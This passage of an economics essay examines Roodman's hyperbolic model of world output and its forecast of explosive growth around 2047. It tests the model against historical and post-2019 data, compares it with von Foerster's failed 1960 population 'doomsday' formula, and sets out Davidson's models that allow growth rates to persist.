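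Davidson examined the effect of the starting date by refitting the model to series that begin in 2000 BCE, 1 CE, 1000, 1300, 1600 and 1800. Every fit implied an eventual explosion, but the explosion came later with the shorter series because the slower growth since 1950 had more influence. He does not find it surprising that every fit implied an explosion, since growth rose on average over each period and the model predicts an explosion from any such rise.

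He concludes that errors in the ancient data weaken the case for the equation much more than they change its forecast. He thinks the data are uncertain enough that true growth may have been roughly constant between 5000 BCE and 1600 CE. If so, maximum likelihood would probably still give a positive B, because growth was so much faster after 1600, but the equation would describe a long, gradual acceleration that never happened.

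## Turning the fitted model into a forecast

With s = 0.000147 and B = 0.552, the fitted equation gives an economy of 2019's size ($73,640 billion) an average growth rate of

0.000147 × 73,640^0.552 ≈ 0.071

or 7.1% a year, which is more than twice the actual rate. Without shocks, the time left is 1/(B·g), or 1/(0.552 × 0.071). That is about 25 years, so output becomes infinite around 2044. With shocks there is no single date, only a spread of dates with a median of 2047.

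### From the estimates to a date

Roodman gets the spread from the Feller process for X = Y^(−B), which reaches zero at an explosion. Depreciation changes the answer by only a few days over this period, so it can be left out. The wait is then

years until explosion = X₀/(a·G)

where X₀ is the value of X in 2019, a measures the strength of the shocks, and G is a random number from a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve that covers only positive values. The average of G is −ν, where ν is a parameter that compares the pull of the trend with the strength of the shocks.

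The estimates are a = e^(−12.66), or about 0.0000032, and ν = −23.78. Since X₀ is 73,640^(−0.552), or about 0.0021, X₀/a is about 650, and the wait is about 650/G years.

| Share of histories that have exploded | Value of G | Wait from 2019 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32.3 | 20 years | 2039 |
| 50% | 23.4 | 28 years | 2047 |
| 95% | 16.4 | 40 years | 2059 |

Roodman publishes the median but not the other two dates, which come from putting his rounded estimates into his formula. The same calculation gives an 8% chance of explosion by 2040, 70% by 2050 and 96% by 2060. The model's median for output in 2030 is about $180 trillion, almost two and a half times the 2019 level.

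Without shocks, the divisor in this formula would be 25.6 and the wait would be 25 years. The Itô correction lowers the divisor to 22.8, which raises the average wait to 28.5 years. The median is slightly below the average because a few possible histories take much longer than the rest.

### How uncertain the date is

The range from 2039 to 2059 reflects only random shocks to future growth, as if the model's parameters were known exactly. Because the parameters are estimates, Roodman gives the median a standard error of 8 years. In his plain-language account, he presents this as a 95% range of plus or minus 16 years, or 2031 to 2063. That range describes where the median might lie, and individual histories would be scattered around the median. Shocks alone give the explosion date a standard deviation of about 6 years, and combining this with the median's standard error of 8 years gives a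 standard deviation of about 10 years.

Neither figure includes the uncertainty about whether the equation is right or about which data to use. The four versions of the output series give quite different dates. The shock ranges below come from the same formula as before.

| Start of series | Data after 1950 | Median date (standard error) | 5% to 95% range from shocks alone | Chance of never exploding, from the start | Chance of never exploding, from 2019 |
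|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Yearly | 2060 (9 years) | 2052–2071 | 97.8% | 10^(−138) |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 2041 (7 years) | 2033–2055 | 61% | 10^(−43) |
| 10,000 BCE | Yearly | 2073 (14 years) | 2065–2083 | 15% | 10^(−153) |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 2047 (8 years) | 2039–2059 | Under one in a billion | 10^(−69) |

When the series starts in 10,000 BCE, switching from ten-year to yearly data after 1950 moves the median by 26 years, to a date well outside the preferred fit's shock range. The median also depends on where the series ends. When Roodman stops his preferred series in 2000, the median explosion date is 2031, and adding the next nineteen years of data makes it sixteen years later. With DeLong's output series, also stopped in 2000, the median is 2022.

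The fits to other quantities give inconsistent dates. Roodman's median date for reaching infinity is 2028 for world income per person and 2175 for world population. But output is population times income per person, so if income per person became infinite in 2028, output would too, unless population fell to zero. The population date probably reflects the worldwide fall in fertility. The dates for output, income per person and population cannot all be right, and their standard errors do not account for the conflict.

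### Why the chance of no explosion is so small

Under the preferred fit, the chance that output never explodes, starting from its 2019 level, is about 10^(−69). To avoid an explosion, the economy would have to shrink towards $69 million, about a millionth of 2019's output, where depreciation outweighs growth. In the model, only a long run of negative shocks can cause such a fall, because the shocks are small, continuous and independent of one another. The equation has no separate term for a nuclear war. Its parameters are also fixed, so the model assumes that the feedback from output to growth can't be permanently lost.

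The exact probability of escape means very little. It depends on roughly the 24th power of the depreciation rate, which the data barely constrain. Doubling that rate makes escape about 14 million times as likely. Across the four samples, which share most of their data, the probability varies by a factor of about 10^110.

Doubt about the equation matters far more. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure that the equation is right, and thinks explosion and no explosion are equally likely if it is wrong. The forecaster would then put the chance of no explosion at 0.5%, almost all of it from the 1% chance that the equation is wrong. Few people would be close to that sure that a four-parameter equation describes all of economic history.

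### The fit from one million BCE

The fit to the longest series with yearly data has the opposite problem. Output starts at $50 million in 1 million BCE, below the estimated threshold of $77 million, so a typical simulated economy dwindles. Roodman calculates that 97.8% of histories never take off. Only one of 99 simulations did, exploding within a quarter of a million years.

Taken literally, this means that civilization was very unlikely. Roodman offers two explanations. The first is the anthropic principle, which holds that what we observe must be compatible with our existence as observers. People can study economic growth only in histories where humanity survived, so seeing a take-off in ours does not show that take-offs are common. The model could be roughly right, in which case we live in one of the rare histories that succeeded.

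Selection of this kind can explain why we observe a take-off, but not why it took so long. The actual economy stayed small for most of a million years before it took off. Under Roodman's estimates, the histories that explode typically do so about 160,000 years after the start, and fewer than one in a million of them takes a million years. This is because an economy near the threshold will usually have moved well away from it, in one direction or the other, within some tens of thousands of years.

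The other explanation is that the model leaves out something important, and Roodman says it surely does. For example, it lacks the Malthusian balance between population and income, which could hold an economy steady for a very long time.

The long waiting time favours this second explanation. A more general reason to be wary of the first is that the anthropic principle could be used to excuse almost any model in which civilization is improbable. The estimated chance of never taking off is also fragile. Using data for every ten years after 1950 lowers it from 97.8% to 61%, with a standard error of about 51 percentage points.

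### What could stop output from becoming infinite

Output cannot become infinite, so the equation must stop holding at some point. Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's report lists infinite output among the objections to models of explosive growth, but Davidson still finds such growth plausible. The objection rules out infinite output but doesn't settle how far output might rise before the equation fails.

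The first omission Roodman discusses is delay. In the model's equation, the economy invests its output at every instant and new ideas spread through the world immediately, whereas real innovations take time to adopt. Roodman suggests that this approximation may be good enough when growth is 1% a year but not when it is 1% an hour. Without shocks, the preferred fit gives the following path.

| Time left before infinity | Growth rate at that moment | Output relative to 2019 |
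|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 7.1% a year | 1 |
| 10 years | 18% a year | 5 times |
| 6 years | 30% a year | 14 times |
| 1 year | 180% a year | 350 times |
| 1 week | About 1% an hour | 450,000 times |

If the approximation holds until growth reaches 1% an hour, correcting it makes little practical difference. Output would stay finite but still become "stupendously" big, in Roodman's word, and he thinks AI would be the most plausible cause. But the approximation could fail earlier, depending on which delays matter. Training a scientist or building a power grid can take a decade, and a decade before the end of this path, output is only about five times its 2019 level.

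The model also assumes that society invests a fixed share of its output. In reality, people would respond to rapid growth and might even anticipate it. They could invest more because returns were high, which would speed up growth, or consume more because they expected to be rich soon, which would slow it. Roodman notes that fixed investment rates may do little harm in a model that settles into steady growth, but they become a serious weakness when the economy changes radically within a few years.

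Production also faces physical limits, because it uses up energy and materials, and the Earth receives only a limited flow of usable energy from the sun and its own interior. These limits do not strictly cap the value of output, which depends on what people want, but Roodman regards this as an academic point. In his model with many inputs, production never depletes the fixed stock of natural resources, so the economy can still explode.

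### When growth uses up its resources

To see what depletion would do, Roodman changes the equation for natural resources, R, to

dR/dt = 0.001·R − 0.01·Y

The stock of resources renews itself by 0.1% a year, while production uses up an amount equal to 1% of output, Y. The stock therefore grows when output is less than a tenth of its size and shrinks when output is more than that. The simulation is otherwise the same as the one that ended in an explosion.

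At first, the change helps. Resources slowly accumulate while the economy is small, and the take-off comes about a thousand years earlier. Then output rises steeply, resources plunge, and output falls to zero with them.

The collapse is sudden because resources have an exponent of only 0.1 in the production formula. Losing 90% of them lowers output by 21% if the other inputs stay the same, and during the take-off those inputs grow fast enough to make up for it. Production therefore keeps rising and depleting the stock until almost nothing is left. The formula gives zero output when resources run out, no matter how much capital and technology remain.

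Roodman chose these numbers for illustration, so the simulation cannot show how likely a collapse is. It also has no prices to make scarce resources expensive, and nobody in it switches to cleaner energy or cuts back. Roodman hopes it is unrealistic for these reasons. The simulation does show that accelerating growth does not have to end in infinity, so the infinities in simpler versions are not a reason to reject all models of this kind.

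The simulation also undermines the figure of 10^(−69). Adding a single input, which the one-variable model cannot represent, turns certain explosion into certain collapse. In his plain-language account, Roodman takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might spike, plunge or do some of both. That is a much weaker claim than a median date of 2047, and the fitted equation gives no useful probabilities for these outcomes.

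### A change of regime, perhaps an early one

Roodman borrows part of this interpretation from the physicists Johansen and Sornette. In 2001 they fitted accelerating curves to world population, world output and stock market indices, and put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years. They argued that infinities in a model never occur in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". One of their examples is a coin spinning on a table. In the idealized equations, it makes infinitely many rotations in a finite time, while a real coin speeds up similarly until friction abruptly stops it.

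They did not claim to know what the new regime would be. Their guesses included a severe recession as the environment deteriorates, a smoother shift to a society that values knowledge over material wealth, and the settlement of other planets, which might start another period of acceleration.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, about 80 years before their critical date. They took this as a sign that the transition had begun, since 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied. This is reasonable on a scale of two millennia, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because it can fit both growth that accelerates until 2050 and growth that slows 80 years earlier.

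It is also of little use to a forecaster, because 80 years is longer than the whole forecast period. A model that is bound to fail at its endpoint may fail well before then, as the population curve did. Von Foerster's date was 2026, but Roodman puts the peak in population growth at 1968, 58 years earlier. An output curve that ends in 2047 and fails equally early would have stopped working in 1989. If it failed 80 years early, using Johansen and Sornette's figure, it would have stopped working in 1967. Growth in world output did slow after 1973.

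Similar dates from different researchers also do little to support the forecast. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* uses data up to 2023 and finds that the hyperbolic phase of population growth, which began around 1700, extrapolates to infinity in 2030. That is only four years from the date published in 1960, despite the long slowdown since.

Output could still turn out differently from population. Roodman points out that output growth has slowed less than population growth, partly because China and other poorer countries have been catching up.

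## Testing the model against past and later data

The fitted equation predicts a range of output for each of the 35 historical steps in the preferred series, so the model can be compared with past data even though nobody can check its median explosion date of 2047 yet. Actual output at each step has a percentile rank within the predicted range. Output in 2019, for example, was at roughly the 22nd percentile of the range predicted from 2010, meaning that about 22% of simulated histories end lower.

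If the equation is right, the ranks should be uniform and independent. Uniform ranks are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, so over many steps about a tenth should lie below the 10th percentile and half below the 50th. If the ranks are independent, knowing one does not help predict the next. The same two tests apply to weather forecasts. When a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain, it should rain on about a fifth of those days, and the forecaster should not be too optimistic for weeks on end.

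### Uniform but not independent

Roodman uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the ranks are uniform. The test finds the largest gap, across all percentiles, between the share of ranks that lie below a percentile and the share that should. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the ranks are uniform. A second test checks whether successive ranks are correlated. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a rejection.

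| Series | Steps | p-value for uniform ranks | p-value for independent ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output from 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 100 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |
| World output from 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 38 | 0.488 | 0.003 |
| World output from 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 97 | 0.005 | Under 0.001 |
| World output from 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 35 | 0.489 | 0.007 |
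| World population | 37 | 0.795 | Under 0.001 |
| World income per person | 35 | 0.019 | 0.050 |
| French income per person | 21 | 0.426 | 0.047 |

The preferred fit passes the first test, but this is weak evidence in its favour. With 35 ranks, the test rejects a fit only if the largest gap reaches about 23 percentage points, so a fit could pass with as many as 40% of the ranks in the bottom fifth. Roodman suspects that the fits with ten-year data pass only because they have so few observations. The test is also lenient because he fitted the parameters to the same data.

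Both fits that use yearly data fail both tests. One likely reason is that their shocks are two to three times as large as the actual swings in modern growth, so too many modern ranks fall near the middle.

The preferred fit fails the test for independence. If its ranks were independent, a correlation this strong would arise by chance only about seven times in a thousand. All the other fits to world output also fail, as does the fit to population, even though its ranks are the most uniform. A series can have about the right number of high and low ranks but still have them in long runs, which the first test cannot detect.

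The abstract of Roodman's paper gives a more favourable picture, reporting that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of their predicted distributions. Those percentiles come from simulated histories that all start in 10,000 BCE, and by modern times these histories have spread so far apart that an observation can easily fall near the middle. The observations also belong to a single path. If output is near the middle of the range in 1600, it will probably still be there in 1700, so a dozen such successes provide little more evidence than one. Predicting each observation from the one before is a much harder test.

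### Expected and actual growth

The next table compares growth rates, which make the equation's errors easier to see. Expected growth is the average rate under the preferred fit for an economy with the output recorded at the start of each period. Actual growth is the compound annual rate in Roodman's series. Where a period is a single step in the data, the last column gives the approximate rank of output at the end of the period, calculated from his rounded estimates.

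| Period | Expected growth per year | Actual growth per year | Rank (percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 CE | 0.16% | 0.04% | Eight steps |
| 1000–1500 | 0.20% | 0.17% | Five steps |
| 1500–1820 | 0.32% | 0.31% | Three steps |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% | 74 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% | 99 |
| 1913–1940 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 87 |
| 1940–1950 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 28 |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 96 |
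| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% | 92 |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 67 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 43 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% | 34 |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 34 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% | 22 |

Using output at the start of each period makes little difference over a decade, but over a millennium it greatly understates the growth the equation implies. Without shocks, an economy that began with the output of the year 1 would reach infinity around 1120. Actual output rose by about half in the first thousand years.

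Growth exceeded the model's predictions throughout the nineteenth century, by an increasing margin. The observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 fall at about the 65th, 74th and 99th percentiles of the model's predictions. Between 1870 and 1913, output grew three times as fast as the equation implies for an economy of that size.

After 1950 the errors reverse direction. Expected growth more than triples, from 1.7% to 6.0% a year, because the economy keeps getting larger. Actual growth peaked at 5.0% in the 1960s and has been between 3% and 4% in every decade since. The ranks fall from the 96th percentile in 1960 to the 22nd in 2019.

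None of the ranks since 1980 is remarkable by itself, since a rank of 22 or lower should occur more than a fifth of the time. Their descending order is stronger evidence against the model, because seven independent ranks would have only a 1 in 5,040 chance of falling in strictly descending order. That figure exaggerates the evidence, however, because people noticed the pattern only after looking at the data.

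From 1950 to 2019, expected growth averaged 3.6% a year and actual growth 3.9%. The equation gets the postwar average nearly right but the direction of change wrong. The direction matters for forecasting because the 2047 date depends on the growth rate continuing to rise as the economy expands.

Older data also contain long runs. Output grew faster than the rate expected at the start of each step in all six steps from 5000 to 200 BCE, then more slowly in all nine steps from 200 BCE to 1000 CE. Errors, interpolation and rounding in the historical series could partly explain these runs. Such problems are much smaller after 1950, so the recent run of declining ranks is better evidence that the shocks are not independent.

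### Predicting from earlier data only

These ranks all come from a fit that already includes the observations it is supposed to predict. For a stricter test, Roodman refits the equation before each observation, using only the earlier data, and simulates 10,000 histories up to that observation's date. Each simulation uses slightly different parameter values to reflect the uncertainty in the estimates. The earliest fits often fail because they have too few observations, and the results become stable only around 1500, which leaves about fifteen usable predictions.

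The same pattern is stronger in this test. Observations from the first century of industrialisation are surprisingly high, and those since 1960 are surprisingly low. In the fit to the whole record, growth falls short of expectations only after 1980. The shortfall probably appears sooner in this stricter test because fits that stop earlier include less of the slowdown and so tend to imply faster growth.

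Even this test is not a true forecast, since Roodman chose the form of the equation in 2020, already knowing the history. But von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed its basic form for population in 1960, without knowing how growth would develop over the next sixty years. The low observations since 1960 are therefore a fairer test of the basic idea than the high ones before then.

### The population forecast for November 2026

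The 1960 forecast is the only one in this literature whose date has come and gone after such a long wait. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, arrived at the formula

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. The next table compares the formula with the population figures in Roodman's series. Actual growth is for the following year, except in the last row, where it is for the year to 2019.

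| Year | Forecast population (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Forecast error | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −8% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | −11% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | −11% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −4% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | +13% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | +59% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
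| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 | +205% | 12.6% | 1.1% |

For three decades the forecast was, if anything, too low. In 1987, when Stuart Umpleby published the note "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, the actual population was about 7% above the formula's prediction, an error no larger than the typical scatter in the original fit. The forecast overtook the actual population between 1993 and 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), also dates the failure to around 1993, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday.

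Population growth fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, about twenty years before total population fell below the forecast. The total stayed above the forecast for that long because population had started out ahead of the curve and grown quickly in the 1960s. Someone comparing only totals in 1990 would have considered the formula a success, even though it implied growth of 2.7% a year and the actual rate was 1.6%. Since about 1980, world output has also grown more slowly than Roodman's equation implies.

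Von Foerster and his colleagues estimated 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, with an error bound of plus or minus 5.5 years, and never claimed to know the exact day. The *New York Times* reported that von Foerster had looked for a suitable date near the middle of that span and found a Friday the thirteenth, according to the *Science* news story excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). Joel Cohen called the choice of von Foerster's birthday a joke and told Gibbs that anyone who read the equation in the paper could see the error bound.

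The bound runs to the middle of 2032, so it has not yet expired. But moving the explosion to that date, with the rest of the formula unchanged, still gives about 33 billion people in November 2026, compared with an actual population of a little over 8 billion. The bound measured how precisely the data determined the date, assuming the curve continued to hold. It did not include the possibility that the curve would stop applying. Roodman's standard error of eight years for his own median date has the same limitation.

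Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday by applying the formula to the evidence of their own day. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Von Foerster and colleagues expected to be within about ten, partly because they were extending the data by only 4%. The apparent improvement in accuracy reflects closer agreement with the estimate made in 1960, not with events. The estimates would converge on a date whether or not population kept following the curve.

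Demographers criticized the forecast immediately, though some of their reasons had little to do with how it eventually failed. One objection was that population cannot double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. The formula's doubling time is about half the time left, so it would not have broken that limit until the spring of 2025, three decades after actual population had fallen below the forecast. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", but it held up for longer than he expected.

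People chose to have fewer children. Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for this possibility. The equation left it out, but von Foerster and colleagues discussed it at length in the paper. They argued that societies could control their growth through a "peoplo-stat", and that stopping growth would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. Mapping Ignorance reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then.

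In October 2026, *Science* published the news story about the forecast and a Perspective by the economist Javier Birchenall, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Birchenall treats the forecast's failure as a warning about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances" (quoted by Slashdot). Rocha replies that Birchenall misses the paper's humour, and that von Foerster wanted to show that past data are a poor guide to systems that can regulate themselves.

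Birchenall's warning applies only partly to output. Fertility fell as people became richer, so more output stopped leading to more people, but nothing has as clearly stopped more output from leading to more capital and research. The failure of the population curve therefore does not settle whether the output curve will fail, but it shows that an accelerating curve can fit two thousand years of data, make good predictions for another thirty years and then fail completely.

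### Forecasts from data ending in 2000

In 2020, Roodman ran two fits to data ending in 2000 to see how much the choice of series mattered. The fits also show what someone using the method in 2000 would have predicted for output, and that forecast can be checked against later data.

For each fit, a smooth curve with the same scale effect and median explosion date approximates the growth that the forecast required.

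| | Roodman's series | DeLong's series | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median explosion date | 2031 | 2022 | None so far |
| Growth rate in 2000 | 5.4% | 8.8% | 4.9% |
| Growth rate in 2019 | 14% | 64% | 2.9% |
| Output in 2019 relative to 2000 | 5 times | 47 times | 2 times |

Growth in 2000 was unusually high, so Roodman's curve started fairly close to the actual rate. The curve then implied that growth would nearly triple by 2019, but actual growth fell. The forecast from DeLong's series had a median explosion date of 2022, which passed without an explosion.

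With Roodman's series, the median predicted explosion was 31 years away in 2000. In 2019, after he added the new data and refitted the equation, it was 28 years away, so the wait had shortened by only three years in nineteen. A forecast is hard to prove wrong when its date moves back nearly as fast as time passes, because that date may never arrive. It is fairer to judge the forecast by the growth it implied for years that have already passed, and by that measure it did badly.

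Some postponement is reasonable, because a smaller economy than expected should take longer to explode and new data should change the estimates. If the equation were right, however, revisions would sometimes make the date earlier. The dates estimated from DeLong's series and Roodman's differ by nine years even when the data end in the same year, so the exact size of the revision is less informative than its direction.

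### Growth since 2019

The years since Roodman's data end provide a small test of the model. For an economy of 2019's size, his preferred fit implies average growth of 7.1% a year. Hou (2026), in *IMF: Global Growth Lowered to 3.1%*, reports that the International Monetary Fund's October 2026 forecast puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. According to earlier IMF figures, output fell by about 3% in the pandemic year of 2020, rebounded by more than 6% in 2021 and grew by 3% to 4% in each of the next three years. Average growth from 2019 to 2026 is therefore about 3% a year, less than half the model's rate.

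At that rate, world output in 2026 is about $90 trillion in Roodman's units, compared with the model's median of about $124 trillion. For an economy of $90 trillion, the model's expected growth has already risen to 8% a year, so the gap widens even if actual growth stays the same.

But this shortfall is far from enough to reject the model. Output of $90 trillion is at about the 16th percentile of the model's range for 2026, so roughly one in six simulated histories has output that low or lower. If growth stayed at 3%, output would not fall below the 5th percentile until the mid-2030s. The model's shocks are so large that chance alone could produce several slow years, or even a slow decade.

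If the shocks are independent but only as large as those in the postwar record, however, seven-year averages of growth would vary by only about half a percentage point, and a shortfall of four points would be practically impossible. Recent growth is therefore strong evidence against a model that combines Roodman's trend with independent shocks of realistic size. Keeping the trend requires either implausibly large shocks or shocks that last for many years, as later models allow.

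Lasting shocks would make the model's recent misses less informative. The slow growth of 2020 to 2026 followed slow growth in the 2010s, and if both have the same cause, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Lasting shocks would also make a rapid return to trend less likely, since an economy growing at 3% this year would probably grow at a similar rate next year.

Slow growth postpones the explosion even if the model's parameters stay as they were in 2019. If the model starts from $90 trillion in 2026, the median date is about 2051 instead of 2047. Each further year of 3% growth would shorten the remaining wait by only about five months. Refitting the equation to the new data would probably push the date back further, as it did between 2000 and 2019.

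A few years of fast growth would be just as hard to interpret. World output grew by 5% a year in the 1960s, more than twice what the equation implies for an economy of that size, and no decade since has matched it.

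## Allowing for persistence in growth rates

Roodman's equation predicts growth from the current level of output alone. It does not use recent growth rates, so although world output grew by about 3.5% a year in the two decades before 2019, it predicts average growth of about 7% for the next year.

Actual growth rates are autocorrelated, meaning they tend to resemble their own recent values. A forecaster who assumed that each decade's growth would match the previous decade's would have been off by about half a percentage point on average from the 1960s to the 2010s. The fitted equation was off by about 1.4 points, even though Roodman had used those decades to fit it. The forecaster would have done worse than the equation only for the 1950s, when growth jumped after a decade of war and recovery.

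### How the omission brings the date forward

Davidson distinguishes two reasons why the model predicts that growth will rise. The first is the scale effect, which raises growth as output rises. The second is that recent growth was below the fitted trend, and in the model this shortfall is a temporary fluctuation that does not affect the next year's growth. The end of the shortfall immediately doubles expected growth to 7.1%, and only the remaining rise, from 7.1% to 30%, comes from the scale effect.

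The jump saves a lot of time because the first increases in growth are the slowest. Without shocks, output growing at rate g reaches infinity after 1/(B·g) years. Subtracting the wait that remains at 30% from the wait at a starting rate g₀ shows that growth takes

(1/B)(1/g₀ − 1/0.3) years

to rise from g₀ to 30%. With B = 0.552, growth needs 45 years to double from 2% to 4%, 23 years to reach 8%, 11 to reach 16% and less than 6 to reach 32%. Starting at 7.1% instead of 3.5% skips about 26 years, and starting there instead of at 2% skips about 65.

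Davidson tested this by scaling down the model's growth at every moment, so that it began at a more realistic rate. The next table compares the median year of 30% growth in his simulations with the formula's result, counting from 2019.

| Growth at the start | Formula | Median in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1% (unadjusted) | 2038 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 2065 | About 2075 |
| 2% | 2104 | About 2110 |

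The formula confirms the direction and rough size of the corrections. It gives earlier dates than the simulations partly because it leaves out noise. Noise makes a typical path grow more slowly than the average rate and delays the date by about two years in the unadjusted model.

Davidson's 2% is roughly the recent growth rate of the richest economies. The equation describes world output, which has grown faster because poorer countries have been catching up, so 3.5% is the more consistent starting point. The 2% case is still useful for showing what would happen if catch-up growth faded before any acceleration began.

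The result is also sensitive to small changes in the recent average. Growth from 2019 to 2026 was closer to 3% a year, and with that rate as the starting point in 2026, the formula gives a date of 2080. This slower growth moved the unadjusted model's median explosion date by only about four years, because it affects that model only by making the economy smaller than it would otherwise have been.

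### Why the spread is too narrow

Persistence also makes extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose growth has a one in ten chance of being very low in any decade. If decades are independent, the chance of two such decades in a row is one in a hundred. If low growth always carries over to the next decade, the chance is one in ten. The same applies to long booms, so a model with independent shocks understates the chance of both very early and very late dates.

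In Davidson's runs of the unadjusted model, the middle 80% of dates for reaching 30% growth lie between 2033 and 2063. He considers this range too narrow. When he halves growth at every moment, so that it starts at 3.55%, the median is 2070 and the middle 80% runs from 2056 to 2136. The shocks in this version are still independent, so most of the widening comes from the slower start, which gives differences between paths more time to build up.

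It is uncertain how much persistence would widen the range, because the shocks in Roodman's fit are already too large for the modern economy and lasting shocks could be smaller. The fit's oversized shocks therefore partly offset its lack of persistence.

Persistence would also make the parameters less certain. As a rough rule for averages, if successive errors have a correlation of 0.4, 35 observations carry about as much information as 15 independent ones. Applying this rule to Roodman's estimate of B would raise the standard error from 0.05 to about 0.08. B would still be about seven standard errors above zero, so autocorrelation of this size is a much greater problem for the forecast date than for the finding that growth accelerated.

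### The growth multiplier

Davidson built a separate model that starts from the current growth rate. In Roodman's equation, doubling output multiplies trend growth by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Davidson also multiplies growth by some factor whenever output doubles, but he draws this factor at random from the historical record.

With doublings as the unit, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from output in 2019 and find the dates at which it was a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, back to 5000 BCE. This gives 16 dates.
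2. Calculate the average growth rate between each pair of neighbouring dates.
3. Divide each growth rate by the one before it. These ratios are the growth multipliers. Growth between 2000 and 2019, for example, was 1.19 times as fast as between 1977 and 2000.
4. Draw one of the multipliers at random and apply it to the latest growth rate. If growth was 4% and the draw is 1.25, the next rate is 5%.
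5. Work out how long output takes to double at the new rate, which is about 14 years at 5%, and repeat from there.

A slow period lowers growth in every later period by the same proportion. Nothing pulls growth back towards a trend that depends on the level of output. Growth is not guaranteed to accelerate, because a run of multipliers below one slows it down.

In his preferred version, Davidson uses periods in which output rises by a factor of 1.6. He also makes older multipliers less likely to be drawn, reducing their weight by 10% for each halving of output. An observation from 1820 has 53% of the weight of one from 2000, and an observation from 3000 BCE has 23%. The median date for 30% growth is 2093, with a 10% chance of reaching it by 2036 and a 70% chance by 2200. In about 15% of simulations, growth never reaches 30%.

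The median is 50 years later than in Roodman's model, but the 10% date moves by only two or three years. Some of the historical multipliers are very large, and drawing one or two of them early is enough to produce explosive growth within decades. Starting from 2% growth instead of the world's recent rate moves the median to between 2120 and 2140, depending on period length.

The median depends heavily on how much weight the older data get:

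| Weight kept per halving of output | Weight of 1820 relative to 2000 | Median, periods of doubling | Median, periods of growth by 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2071 | 2084 |
| 90% | 53% | 2075 | 2093 |
| 80% | 26% | 2090 | 2130 |
| 70% | 5% | 2105 | 2274 |

Davidson considers the last two rows unreasonable for a forecast this long, because the past fifty years would dominate it. The first row shows the effect of persistence alone, which delays the median by roughly 30 to 40 years.

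Whenever the simulation draws a multiplier, it adds a copy to the list, so later draws are more likely to repeat it. Davidson expects this feature to be controversial, but argues that someone who had lived through five periods of slowing growth would, and should, expect more of the same. The feature accounts for much of the chance of never reaching 30%. Without it, every simulation eventually reaches 30%, and the 70% date moves from 2200 to 2147, though the median changes only slightly, to 2090.

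The model uses very little information. Sixteen dates give 15 growth rates and only 14 multipliers. The product of the multipliers is the last growth rate divided by the first, so without the discount their geometric average depends only on those two rates. A sudden jump would give the same average as steady acceleration between the same two rates, although the multipliers would vary more.

This makes the result less sensitive to errors in the middle of the record. When Davidson starts the data in 1 CE, 1000 or 1300 instead of 10,000 BCE, the multiplier's median stays between 2082 and 2092, while the median from Roodman's model moves from 2043 to as late as 2098. With data from 1800 onward, both medians are later than 2200.

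### Between no persistence and full persistence

Davidson thinks a model that treats recent growth as the new normal overcorrects if that growth has been unusually slow. He thinks Roodman's dates are too early, but that the multiplier's are probably too late because growth should return at least part of the way to its long-run trend. He suggests that a realistic model would lie between the two, but he did not build one.

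The suggestion is to let each shock contain part of the previous one:

Rₜ = ε·Rₜ₋₁ + new random shock

Here Rₜ is the random part of growth in period t, and ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0, the shocks are independent, as in Roodman's model. With ε = 1, they never fade, which is close to the growth multiplier. The half-life, the time a shock takes to lose half its effect, is a convenient way to describe values in between. With yearly periods, ε = 0.97 gives a half-life of about 23 years.

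A simple calculation without new shocks shows how this would change the date. In 2019, growth was 3.5%, about half the fitted trend rate of 7.1%. Suppose the ratio of actual to trend growth gradually rises toward one while the scale effect raises the trend as before.

| Half-life of the shortfall | Year growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|
| None (shortfall ends at once) | 2038 |
| 20 years | 2051 |
| 50 years | 2056 |
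| Shortfall never fades | 2065 |

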